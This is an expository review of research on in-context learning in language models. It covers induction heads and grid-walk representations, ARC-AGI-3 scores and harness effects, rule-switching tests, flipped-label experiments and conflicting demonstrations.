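If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, the two words must be neighbours on the grid, so "bird" is a valid continuation whenever "apple" comes up again. A model can find this continuation with an induction head, without a map of the grid. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, ICLR Blogposts 2026) argues that Llama-3.1-8B does this.

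Arditi first repeated the 4-by-4 experiment. After about 1,000 words, the model gave valid neighbours about 90% of the total probability. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads cut this to about 40%. Switching off the 32 heads that attend most strongly to the previous token, which induction heads depend on, cut it to about 30%. Switching off 32 random heads instead lowered it only to about 85%.

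The grid still appeared on the plot without the induction heads, but not without the previous-token heads. Arditi's explanation is that a previous-token head mixes each word's vector with the previous word's, and in a random walk the previous word is always a neighbour on the grid. To check this, Arditi assigned 16 random vectors to the positions of a grid and added to each the average of its neighbours. A grid appeared on the plot after one round of this mixing. On this account, the grid in the activations is a by-product of how the model copies pairs. Arditi acknowledged that this does not explain why the grid appears only late in the walk, even though previous-token heads are active from the start.

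Models probably do more than copy word pairs from the prompt. *Belief or Circuitry?* mixed walks over a grid and a ring that used the same 16 words. When the mix was equal, Llama-3.1-8B's activations represented both layouts in separate directions, whereas simple copying should have blended them. Adding the average difference between grid and ring activations to the model's activations on a ring prompt moved its predictions about 45% of the way towards those for a grid. The same edit had much less effect on specific pairs that were missing from the prompt, so local copying seems to matter too.

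*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) used a harder version of the task, in which each position on a hidden 4-by-4 grid produces one of four words at random. The model predicted transitions that had not occurred in its context, which it could not have done by copying pairs from that context.

### Predicting after an instruction

Continuing a walk is a weak test of whether a model can use a layout, because a model can do very well by copying. Lepori and colleagues therefore tested whether models could use the layout later, or for a different purpose. They ran four open models (Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights, and OLMo-2-13B) on 4-by-4 and 5-by-5 grids and on lines of 16 and 25 words. For the lines, the models read random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk. The activations generally came to match the layout, as Park and colleagues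 had found, although in some cases the match later got worse.

Their first experiment changed only where the walk appeared. In one condition, it formed the start of the model's own reply, and the model had to continue it. In the other, it was in the user's message with an instruction to predict the next word, so a few formatting tokens separated the walk from the answer. Across 1,000 arrangements of the words, the models reliably gave a valid word in the first condition and struggled in the second.

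The layout was at least as readable from the activations in the second condition, so the models had not failed to learn it. Extending the walk to 1,500 tokens didn't help. On Arditi's account, the failure may have a simpler cause. The last token before the answer is now a formatting marker instead of a word from the walk, so an induction head has no pair from the walk to complete. The experiment may therefore be evidence that pair copying is fragile, and only weak evidence about the use of a map.

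### Two steps down

The second experiment, which Lepori and colleagues call adaptive world modelling, is harder to solve by copying. The model reads a random walk, then a few examples of a rule that links one position to another, and then a new word to apply the rule to. The prompt never states the rule, which might be "one step down" or "two steps down".

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* and included a prompt short enough to work through by hand. Its walk has 48 words, all names of fruit. Six examples follow: peach gives apple, citrus gives strawberry, lemon gives cherry, lime gives fig, berry gives banana and prune gives tomato. The model must then work out what pear gives.

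The walk and the examples fit together in only one arrangement, apart from turning or flipping the whole grid:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | peach | lemon | pear | prune |
| Row 2 | citrus | lime | berry | plum |
| Row 3 | apple | cherry | cucumber | tomato |
| Row 4 | strawberry | fig | banana | (not visited) |

Every example moves two steps down, so pear gives cucumber. In the walk, pear appears only next to lemon, so a solver has to infer from how the other words fit together that berry is directly below pear.

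Lepori and colleagues tested each combination of rule and layout on 1,000 arrangements, usually with ten examples per prompt. The open models did best on the 4-by-4 grid, where they got about 40% correct for both one-step and two-step rules. For one-step rules, guessing a word that appeared next to the given word in the walk would score about 52% to 53% on lines and 31% to 33% on grids, so 40% on a grid is a small improvement over guessing.

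The two-step result is also weaker than it looks. On a 4-by-4 grid, no word can be both an input and an output of the two-step rule. Lepori and colleagues had to use six examples because only eight valid pairs exist. As Matsutani and colleagues point out for their own version, six examples and the question use up 13 of the 16 words. A model that picks one of the other three at random will be right a third of the time without knowing the layout. In the pear example, only plum, cucumber and the unvisited word are left.

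### Why Lepori and colleagues call the layout inert

A model could fail this task because it can't work out the rule from the examples, even if it uses the layout well. To test this, Lepori and colleagues gave the models the coordinates of every word. Accuracy rose substantially, and some models scored above 75% on the 4-by-4 grid, so difficulty working out the rule explains only part of the failure.

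They then compared the activations for the same words in the walk and in the examples. The normalised Dirichlet energy was higher in the examples, so the layout was less clear in the part of the prompt where the model needed it. Accuracy did not improve with longer walks or with the addition of three solved tasks that had the same words in the same positions, although the solved tasks should have made it obvious that the walk and the examples were related.

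Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert in a given context if researchers can decode it from the activations but it plays no causal role in the response. They concluded that the layouts were largely inert. The taxi model showed the same distinction between having a structure and using it, because it had a good map but could lose track of its position on it.

But accuracy and energy measurements can't establish what causes an answer. Matsutani and colleagues ran a causal test on three Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. They removed the part of the activations that encodes the layout and, as a control, an equally large random part. If the models were using the layout, removing it should have done more damage than removing the random part. In 14 of the 15 combinations of model and layout, it did less, which supports Lepori and colleagues' conclusion for the original form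 of the task.

### What written reasoning changes

A model with a chain of thought can also use the walk by writing down which words are neighbours, building the grid in text and then counting two steps. To see whether this helps, Lepori and colleagues gave the task to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, with walks of 1,500 tokens or 1,500 pairs of neighbours. Several did much better than the open models on lines, but accuracy collapsed on grids.

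Part of the reason may be that two steps on a grid can lead to as many as eight other words, while two steps along a line lead to at most two. It is also easier to make a mistake in the written layout when each word has up to four neighbours.

Both Gemini models reached the maximum score when the prompt stated the layout. When Lepori and colleagues asked them to describe the structure behind a walk, the models often, but not always, recognised a grid of the right size. An answer counted as correct even if it put the words in the wrong places. Telling the models the size of the grid, and that the examples link positions on it, raised accuracy, but they still made errors. These results suggest that the models had trouble reconstructing the layout from the walk, not applying it once they had it.

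Lepori and colleagues also tested models with little or no reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro requires at least 128 tokens of reasoning, and restricting it to that minimum generally hurt its performance. Gemini 2.5 Flash can run without reasoning, and in many cases it did much better that way, especially at predicting the next word on a line. They speculate that without written reasoning, Flash has to rely on its internal representations, which may be more accurate than its reasoning. If so, at least some models can use these representations on some tasks.

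### Solved examples from other grids

The models in Lepori and colleagues' third experiment date from 2025. Matsutani and colleagues tested newer ones and added up to 32 solved tasks to the prompt before the question. Each solved task has its own walk, examples and answer, with the words in new positions, so the model can't copy an answer from one task to another. Accuracy improved in all nine models. It improved even when the solved tasks used layouts of a different shape from the one in the question.

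With 32 solved tasks, GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy without a chain of thought. But a model can also learn from the solved tasks to answer by elimination, choosing a word that the examples haven't used. To measure this, Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the walk in the question, which destroys the layout but leaves elimination possible. The Qwen3 models did almost as well with the shuffled walk, so most of their improvement probably came from elimination. The newer models, GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus, did clearly worse. With the intact walk, they also chose the right word from the last three candidates more often than chance, so they must have been using information from the walk.

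A linear probe on the Qwen3 models' activations recovered which words were neighbours about equally well with no solved tasks and with 32, so the solved tasks didn't make the layout any clearer. However, they changed which directions in the activations encoded the layout, and the activations for the words in the examples came to reflect it more closely. Matsutani and colleagues concluded that solved tasks help a model use a layout it has already encoded.

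The causal evidence for this is less clear. Removing the layout did more damage relative to the random control with 16 solved tasks than with none, and the change was statistically significant in 12 of the 15 combinations. But averaged over all 15, removing the layout lowered the log probability of the right answer by about 0.08 both with and without solved tasks, while the damage from the random control fell from about 0.18 to 0.06. The relative change therefore came from the control. Solved tasks may make the models more robust in general, while their dependence on the layout stays about the same.

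These tests also don't show whether reasoning models still fail on grids. Matsutani and colleagues set reasoning to "none" or "low" and limited answers to 16 tokens, so the 2026 models had almost no room to write out a grid. The high scores depended on solved tasks from similar worlds. A model in an unfamiliar environment may not have these, particularly if it has to discover the rules by acting.

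## Games whose rules must be found by playing

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games with no instructions and no solved examples. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, released it in March 2026. A player has to act to find out what each control does and what counts as winning, whereas the models that read a random walk over a grid of words only had to observe. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the model learns from the official test prompt only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to format its replies.

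### How a game works

At each turn the player sees one or more frames, each a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours, and chooses one action. The actions vary by game and can include five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Nothing moves between turns, so a player can think for as long as it likes. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go", which limits how much a model can guess from its training.

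In ls20, one of the 25 public games, the player starts in a small maze. After a few key presses, the player can see that the keys move a block up, down, left and right. A bar shrinks with each move, and when it runs out, the player loses one of three lives. One symbol is in the corner of the screen, and a similar one, turned a different way, is inside a door. Moving the block to the door does nothing at first. But when the block crosses a certain tile, the symbol in the corner turns by 90 degrees. The player can now guess that the two symbols have to match, go back over the tile until they do, and return to the door, which ends the level. Later levels add tiles that change the symbol's shape or colour.

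According to *ARC-AGI-3*, a player pressing keys at random has a 1 in 355 chance of winning the first level. First levels are deliberately easy, and the designers checked that random play did not beat the later ones.

### Scoring against people

The score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions / model actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

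The paper's text gives 115% as the maximum, but its printed formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%. If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Official runs stop at five times that baseline, where a level would score 4%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5. A model that clears only the first three levels, at the human pace, gets (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40% for the game. If it needs twice as many actions on each, it gets 10%. A model can therefore score low because it found the rules slowly or because it never found them.

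The foundation set the baseline by having ten members of the public try each game for the first time. For each level, it ranked those who finished it by how many actions they took and used the upper median, such as the third of five. It accepted a game only if at least two people completed every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each game, not that each person could solve all of them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

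### The rise in scores

The foundation's main results come from 55 "semi-private" games, which it keeps unpublished and which are harder than the public ones. When it released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50% according to the rescored figures in the April edition of *ARC-AGI-3*. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% at the only reasoning setting tested, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

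Several models have since reached or come close to the maximum, including three that ARC Prize's *Results* lists from November 2026: Claude Fable 5.2 (97.72%), Gemini 4 Carbon (99.09%) and GPT-6.2 (100.00%). The list omits the harness used for each score. Its figure for GPT-6, 99.95%, matches the higher of Astra's two results, so the November scores may come from a similar setup.

Other recent models still score very low on ARC-AGI-3, even though they are good at inferring rules from examples. In the two earlier benchmarks in the series, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the model sees a few pairs of grids, before and after a transformation, and must apply the same transformation to a new grid. In ARC-AGI-3, the model has to discover the rules instead of being shown them.

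| Model, 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 (shown) | ARC-AGI-2 (shown) | ARC-AGI-3 (discovered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Muse Spark Open | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |

Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 are almost level on the first two benchmarks and 70 points apart on the third. This may be partly because the older benchmarks no longer measure what they used to. The foundation believes that developers' training data now densely covers puzzles of that type. It cites a reasoning trace in which Gemini 3 used the benchmark's standard colour code, although the prompt had not mentioned that code. The scoring formula also severely penalises models that learn slowly, and differences between harnesses could account for some of the gap.

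### What each harness keeps

Astra had the same weights in both September tests, so the 37-point difference must come from the way the two harnesses handled context.

On the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes in its replies. OpenAI investigated this harness after GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored just 7.8%, and found that it deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, a frame is 4,096 characters, so at most about 42 frames would fit.

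In ls20, a model might notice that a tile rotates the symbol and record this only in its private reasoning. On the next turn, it would have to work the rule out again from the frames. Once those frames had dropped out of the context, it would have to go back to the tile. If it had written the rule in its notes, it could read the rule there.

The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed for managing context. For Astra, it preserves the hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter version. When OpenAI tried the same two features with GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this result, but the foundation's own tests of Astra point the same way:

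| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort hardly matters with the Provider Adapter, but it matters a great deal on the Standard harness, probably because the model there has to reconstruct so much on each turn. Oddly, the bottom row shows that Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little, possibly because a model without private reasoning does its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. That row also suggests that preserving private reasoning is only part of the Provider Adapter's benefit, since in that condition there should be little or none to preserve. But the foundation's comparison changes retained reasoning and compaction at the same time, so it can't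 separate their effects.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, used scores from different harnesses. With both models on the Standard harness, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

The foundation and OpenAI have disagreed about which harness is fairer. In March, the foundation argued that a generally intelligent system should not need outside help tailored to the task. OpenAI argues that a test should use the settings people use in practice. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, has accepted much of OpenAI's argument. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he said that general-purpose settings are acceptable if they are open to all users and were not developed for the benchmark, though he acknowledged they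 can make comparisons between providers uneven. The foundation now reports both results.

### Whether the model or its notes hold the rule

The weights do not change during a game, so a discovered rule has to be in the context, whether in the model's notes, in its retained reasoning, or only implicitly in the record of moves and frames. ARC Prize published some of Astra's notes. For s5i5, a game with coloured bars of adjustable length, one note recorded where to click for each operation: "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)". Another listed the order in which to lengthen and shorten the bars. Someone with these notes could use part of what Astra had learned without repeating its experiments.

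A model can also play well using notes written by a different model. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% on the public games using manuals written by GPT-5.6. This is a company's account of its own product, and the public games are the easier ones. For a rough comparison, the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 35% in the foundation's own tests. If the manuals account for most of the difference, they can hold nearly everything a model needs to know about a game. However, Gemini 3.7 Flash was following stated rules and discovered very little itself.

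Better memory helps a model only if it has found something useful to remember. Researchers at Duke University used three public games to develop a harness that let the model search its history with Python code. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, this harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of a fourth game, tr87, but left it at 0.0% on a fifth, bp35. The ARC Prize Foundation took this as evidence that such harnesses contain strategies suited to particular games. Its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* also lists a harness that scored 95.3% on the public games, but people had found the rules of those games and built as much of their knowledge as possible into the harness.

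### Once the rule is known

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even in games they solved. It describes leading models' performance as close to all or nothing, because a model plays about as efficiently as a person once it has understood how a game works.

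*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) found something similar with SARBLOH, an agent that writes search programs in Python and then carries out whole paths at once. In one run it cleared 143 of the 183 public levels, typically with 77% of the human number of actions, and it matched or beat the human baseline on two thirds of them. Its overall score was only 59.4%. Players must clear each game's levels in order, so the levels an agent misses are always the last ones, which carry the most weight.

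Both findings suggest that the hard part is working out the rules, not carrying out a plan. However, the evidence from SARBLOH is weaker than it looks, because its efficiency figures cover only the levels it cleared, which were presumably the easier ones for it. This hardly affects Astra's figures, since Astra cleared almost every level.

Models may also fail because they form a wrong rule. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* compared the two models' recorded reasoning with a written strategy for each public game. In the main failure, a model correctly saw what an action did on the screen but drew a false conclusion about how the game worked. In ls20, for example, a model might see the symbol turn and decide that the tile was the goal, and it would have to give up that theory to recover.

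### An agent trained to experiment

The language models in these tests were not, as far as the foundation could ensure, trained for its games. In an earlier project, DeepMind trained an agent specifically to discover rules. This Adaptive Agent, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), plays in a simulated 3D world where objects can change or vanish when they touch. The rules for these changes differ from task to task, and the agent can't always see them.

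During training, the agent attempted each task several times in a row. The world reset between attempts but the agent kept its memory, so it could earn more reward by using an early attempt to learn how the objects behaved. Training adjusted the agent's weights over a vast number of such tasks, favoring those that were neither too easy nor too hard. The weights then stayed fixed. On new tasks, the agent improved from one attempt to the next, over about as many attempts as human players needed.

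The Adaptive Agent adapted better when it was trained on a larger pool of tasks, much as Raventós and colleagues found for regression. Its tasks were much less varied than the requests people make of a language model. The rules also stayed the same across all attempts at a task, so once the agent had found a rule, it never had to drop it partway through the task.

The same is largely true of ARC-AGI-3. *Schema* (2026) describes how successive levels recombine a game's mechanics into harder puzzles, so what a player learned early usually remains useful. A near-perfect score is therefore weak evidence of what the model would do if a control stopped working as before.

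### When the rule changes without notice

Psychologists have used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test since the 1940s to study how people find hidden rules. The player sees four reference cards: one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. The player matches each new card to one of these by a hidden rule, such as colour, and hears only "right" or "wrong". After a run of correct answers, usually ten, the rule changes to shape or number without the player being told.

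Suppose that the rule has just changed from colour to shape:

| Turn | New card | Player puts it with | Matched by | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two red crosses | One red triangle | Colour | Wrong |
| 2 | Three blue stars | Four blue circles | Colour | Wrong |
| 3 | One yellow circle | One red triangle | Number | Wrong |
| 4 | Four green triangles | One red triangle | Shape | Right |

A plain accuracy score counts all three errors equally, but only the one on turn 2 is a perseverative error, meaning a choice that follows the old rule after feedback has shown that it no longer works. The player could not have avoided the error on turn 1, and on turn 3 the player reasonably tried a different rule, which was also wrong. An ideal player who knows the three possible rules makes one unavoidable error after each change and has an even chance of making a second. This player therefore averages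 about 1.5 errors per change, none of them perseverative.

*Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test* (Hao, Alexandre and Yu, 2025) evaluates GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the test. When the models read descriptions of the cards and used a chain of thought, they switched rules at least as well as people. Their performance depended heavily on the prompt and on whether they received text or images. These models are now old, so their failures are weak evidence about current ones. Their successes are also hard to interpret, because the test is famous. A model that recognises it may already know from training that the rule will change and which rules are possible, which would leave it much less to discover.

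Reversal-learning tasks are simpler but add chance. Button A might give a reward 80% of the time and button B 20%, until the probabilities swap without notice. A single loss on A is weak evidence of a swap, so a good player will often choose A again.

How long a player should stay with a button that starts losing depends on how likely a swap seemed beforehand. Suppose a player starts with no preference and wins on A ten times in a row, and each win is four times as likely if A is the better button than if B is. A player who assumes that the buttons never swap reaches odds of about a million to one in favour of A (4^10), and needs ten straight losses to return to even odds. For a player who allows a 5% chance of a swap before each turn, the odds level off at about 14 to 1, and after two losses in a row B has a 57% chance of being the better button. Both players update correctly on their own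 assumptions. The first keeps choosing A for too long because it assumed that the buttons never swap, and a model trained mostly on games with fixed rules might do so for the same reason.

A harness feature that helps a player find a rule can also make it harder to drop one. Astra's note about where to click to rotate a bar saved it from rediscovering the control, but if the control moved, the note would give it a reason to keep clicking in the wrong place. A harness that discarded old frames would make the first rule harder to find but might make it easier to abandon. In ls20, an experimenter could measure the two abilities separately by changing which tile turns the symbol partway through the game. The player's needless returns to the old tile would count as perseveration, and the number of moves it spent looking for the new one would measure discovery.

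## Examples that contradict what the model learned in training

When the examples in a prompt contradict something a model learned in training, the model has to override that default to adopt the new rule. A player of ls20 faces little such conflict because it has no firm expectation about what a coloured tile will do. Researchers usually study the conflict by giving a model a familiar task and changing the labels.

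### Flipped and unrelated labels

Suppose a prompt contains four film reviews with the wrong labels:

- "A warm and funny film": negative
- "Dull from start to finish": positive
- "The cast is superb": negative
- "I wanted my money back": positive

If the examples in a prompt label praise as "negative", a model that follows them should label the review "A complete delight" as "negative", even though its usual label would be "positive". Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, ran this kind of test on six classification tasks, with 16 examples per label. They scored answers by the labels' usual meanings, so a model that followed the flipped examples perfectly would score close to 0%. In another version, they replaced the labels with unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar", so the model had no usual meanings to override.

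The table shows the expected results for a model that only recognises the task and for one that learns the labels from the examples, assuming both read reviews well.

| Labels in the examples | Only recognises the task | Learns the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | High score | High score |
| Random | High score | About 50% |
| Flipped | High score | Close to 0% |
| Foo and bar | About 50% | High score |

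When the labels in the examples were flipped, smaller models hardly changed their answers. Measured against the usual labels, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with no labels flipped to 22.5% with all of them flipped. If it had followed the flipped examples every time and made as many classification errors as before, it would have scored 9.7%, so its score is consistent with following them on about 84% of questions. The lowest accuracy among Google's PaLM models was 31%.

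Wei and colleagues concluded that models gain the ability to override a default as they get larger. But all the GPT-3 models stopped at about 50%, including the largest, which apparently has 175 billion weights. Wei and colleagues classed it as "small" because it behaved like the small models, which makes their explanation partly circular. Llama-3.1-8B, with only 8 billion weights, adopted swapped sentiment labels in Bigelow and colleagues' tests, so although size may help, no fixed size seems necessary.

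Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, had opposite effects on the two tests. It made PaLM better at learning the arbitrary labels foo and bar, with a gain of 9.6% for the smallest model. With flipped labels, however, the instruction-tuned versions never scored below chance. Since they could learn arbitrary labels from examples, their trouble with flipped ones probably came from a stronger tendency to use the labels' usual meanings. Instruction tuning doesn't always have this effect, since text-davinci-002, which did follow flipped labels, belongs to a family that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions.

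In Kossen, Gal and Rainforth's *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), LLaMa and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with the usual ones, even at the largest number of examples tested. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about how often current models follow flipped labels.

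### Tasks with unfamiliar data

Another approach is to choose tasks where the model has no ready answer and see what it learns from the examples. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) did this with nine formal tasks, collecting 1.89 million test predictions from each of four models. In one task, the model decides whether a string of ones and zeros has an even number of zeros; in another, whether a list of moves leads out of a maze.

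Accuracy rose steadily with the number of examples and peaked on average at 50 to 100, far more than most prompts contain. With that many examples, replacing the instructions with random words made little difference, so the models must have been inferring the task from the examples. The order of the examples and the proportion of each label also stopped mattering much.

Changing the test data mattered more. Accuracy fell as the test strings became less like the examples, especially when the model used a chain of thought or an automatically optimised prompt. For example, suppose the examples label 1001 and 1010 "yes" and 0111 and 0001 "no". The true rule is that a "yes" string has an even number of zeros, but "starts with 1" also fits all four. The two rules give different labels for 0101, which has two zeros but starts with 0. A model that learned the simpler pattern would do well until such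 strings appeared in the test.

De Wynter concluded that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one. Average accuracy on closely related tasks differed by as much as 31%, and simple methods such as decision trees beat the models' average in half the tasks. The four models, which include GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, are now old, and de Wynter excluded reasoning models, so the results don't show how well a current model would find the true rule if it could test several candidates in writing.

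### How training affects the choice of rule

When several rules fit the examples, training influences which one a model prefers. *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows these preferences with a task that can be drawn as a map. Each input is a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, so the 10,000 possible inputs form a square. A straight line divides the square, and pairs are labeled "Baz" on one side and "Rud" on the other.

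Confavreux and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B up to 200 examples of each label, either in the prompt or as training data for fine-tuning. They asked for a label for every pair and compared the model's decision boundary with the true one. The two methods reached similar accuracy on new pairs but produced different boundaries, particularly with few examples.

With examples in the prompt, the model's boundary shifted towards the diagonal, which separates pairs by which number is larger. The fitted boundary was too steep when the true angle was 30 degrees and too shallow when it was 60. For example, the pair (80, 75) lies above a 30-degree boundary, but a model that only compares the numbers would put it below because 75 is less than 80. The model also tended to give the same label to pairs that shared a number with an example. Traces of both biases remained after 200 examples of each label. The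 bias towards the diagonal was weaker with fine-tuning.

The order of the examples could matter even more. When the labels strictly alternated between Baz and Rud, the model ignored the numbers in all ten runs and gave every new pair the next label in the sequence. Alternating the labels was the wrong rule for the task, but it fit the examples perfectly. Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect.

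Qwen3-8B and two Gemma 3 models showed similar preferences on the number task, and several newer or larger models did worse than Llama-3-8B overall. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect these preferences to disappear in larger models.

### One wrong example

The examples in a prompt can also contradict each other. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, tested what happens when one is wrong. One of their prompts contains these sums, where the question mark stands for an unknown operation:

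- 8 ? 6 = 14
- 3 ? 5 = 8
- 7 ? 2 = 5
- 9 ? 4 = 13

In one task, the model has to work out 6 ? 3. The ? means addition in three examples and subtraction in one, so the answer should be 9. A model that follows the wrong example would answer 3. In a second task, the model learns invented words for colours and objects, and one example translates a colour wrongly.

Jiao and colleagues tested four models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. A single wrong example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. Accuracy still fell when the other seven examples were correct, and the size of the drop depended on where the wrong example stood in the list. On the arithmetic task, when the wrong example turned a right answer from Qwen3-4B into a wrong one, the model used the operation from that example 81% of the time.

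An ideal learner that expected occasional errors would rarely make this mistake. Suppose each example shows the true operation with probability 0.9 and each of the other two with probability 0.05. Each example of addition multiplies the odds of addition over subtraction by 18, and each example of subtraction divides them by 18. After three examples of addition and one of subtraction, the odds are 18², or 324 to 1. After seven and one, they are about 34 million to 1. The models gave the wrong example too much weight, even allowing for a much higher error rate.

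### How rules compete inside the network

Jiao and colleagues then looked for the conflict in the models' activations. Linear probes detected both the correct and the wrong operation in the early and middle layers. To see when the models turned this information into an answer, they used the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to an earlier layer to show what it would predict there. Both operations became likely predictions only in the late layers. In the latest layer of one comparison, the wrong example lowered the probability of the correct operation from 0.53 to 0.39 and raised that of the wrong one from zero to 0.22.

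Jiao and colleagues traced the problem to two groups of attention heads. "Vulnerability heads", mostly in the early and middle layers, give unusual attention to certain positions in the list, and their output changes sharply if the example there is wrong. "Susceptible heads", mostly in the late layers, shift their output towards the wrong operation. Switching off a few heads from either group generally made the models more accurate when one example was wrong, while switching off random heads made them slightly less accurate.

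The repair had only a small effect, though. At best, it raised accuracy by 11.1% for Llama-3.2-3B, 10.3% for Qwen3-0.6B, 4.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.9% for Qwen3-4B, relative to each model's earlier accuracy. Other parts of the network must also contribute to the errors, particularly in the two larger models.

In these tasks, training supplies no answer, so the examples conflict only with each other. When the context conflicts with training, the network can also keep what it learned alongside what the context shows, as it kept the calendar order in Park and colleagues' experiment with the days of the week. Fine-tuning may remove more of the old structure. On Confavreux and colleagues' number task, fine-tuning made the activations cluster by label, while examples in a prompt preserved much more of the difference between inputs.

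Jiao and colleagues report that Halawi and colleagues identified attention heads that promote wrong answers when the examples in a prompt are false. Such heads could help a false rule in the prompt override a true answer learned in training. It is unclear whether the same heads determine the outcome in both kinds of conflict. However, half of the top 20 susceptible heads in Qwen3-4B were the same for arithmetic and invented words, which suggests that the mechanism is partly general.

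### Rare categories

Pelusi, Braghin and Trombetta (2026), in *Categorical Prior Lock-in*, argue that some defaults are beyond the reach of examples. They asked two 7-billion-weight models to generate 10,000 realistic credit card records after seeing none, one, five or ten real ones. The real data contains 494 different jobs, and 0.58% of the transactions are fraudulent. To compare the generated jobs with the real ones, they used total variation distance:

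distance = ½ × sum over jobs of |real share − generated share|

The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no jobs in common. With ten examples, it was 0.98 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.95 for Mistral-7B, so both models still generated mostly jobs that were rare or absent in the real data. Neither generated any fraudulent transactions. Pelusi and colleagues concluded that examples cannot change a model's defaults for a large set of categories, and that updating the weights appears to be necessary.

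The experiment is too small to support this. The most common job makes up 0.75% of the real records, so ten jobs can cover at most 7.5%. A generator that used only the jobs in its examples would have a distance of at least 0.925, and Mistral was already close to that. There are far fewer US states than jobs, and the distance for states fell from about 0.73 to 0.38 for Qwen and from 0.74 to 0.30 for Mistral, so the models did adapt to some categories.

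The missing fraud is also weak evidence, because ten random records would include no fraud about 94% of the time. The sampling method also kept only the most likely options that together made up 95% of the probability, so a model that gave every transaction the correct 0.58% chance of being fraudulent would never have generated a fraudulent one.

Fine-tuning on a tenth of the data lowered Qwen's distance for jobs to 0.16. But it also gave the model far more than ten records, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from changing the weights and how much came from the extra data. The study does show that a handful of examples is a poor way to convey a long list of rare categories.

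### Compared with an ideal learner

In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) calculated how much can be learned from examples of rules that very short computer programs can express, which helps in judging whether a model has learned enough from them. They defined a simple machine with five kinds of instruction and listed all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions. An ideal learner starts by giving shorter programs more weight, discards those that contradict the examples, and predicts by taking a weighted average of the rest.

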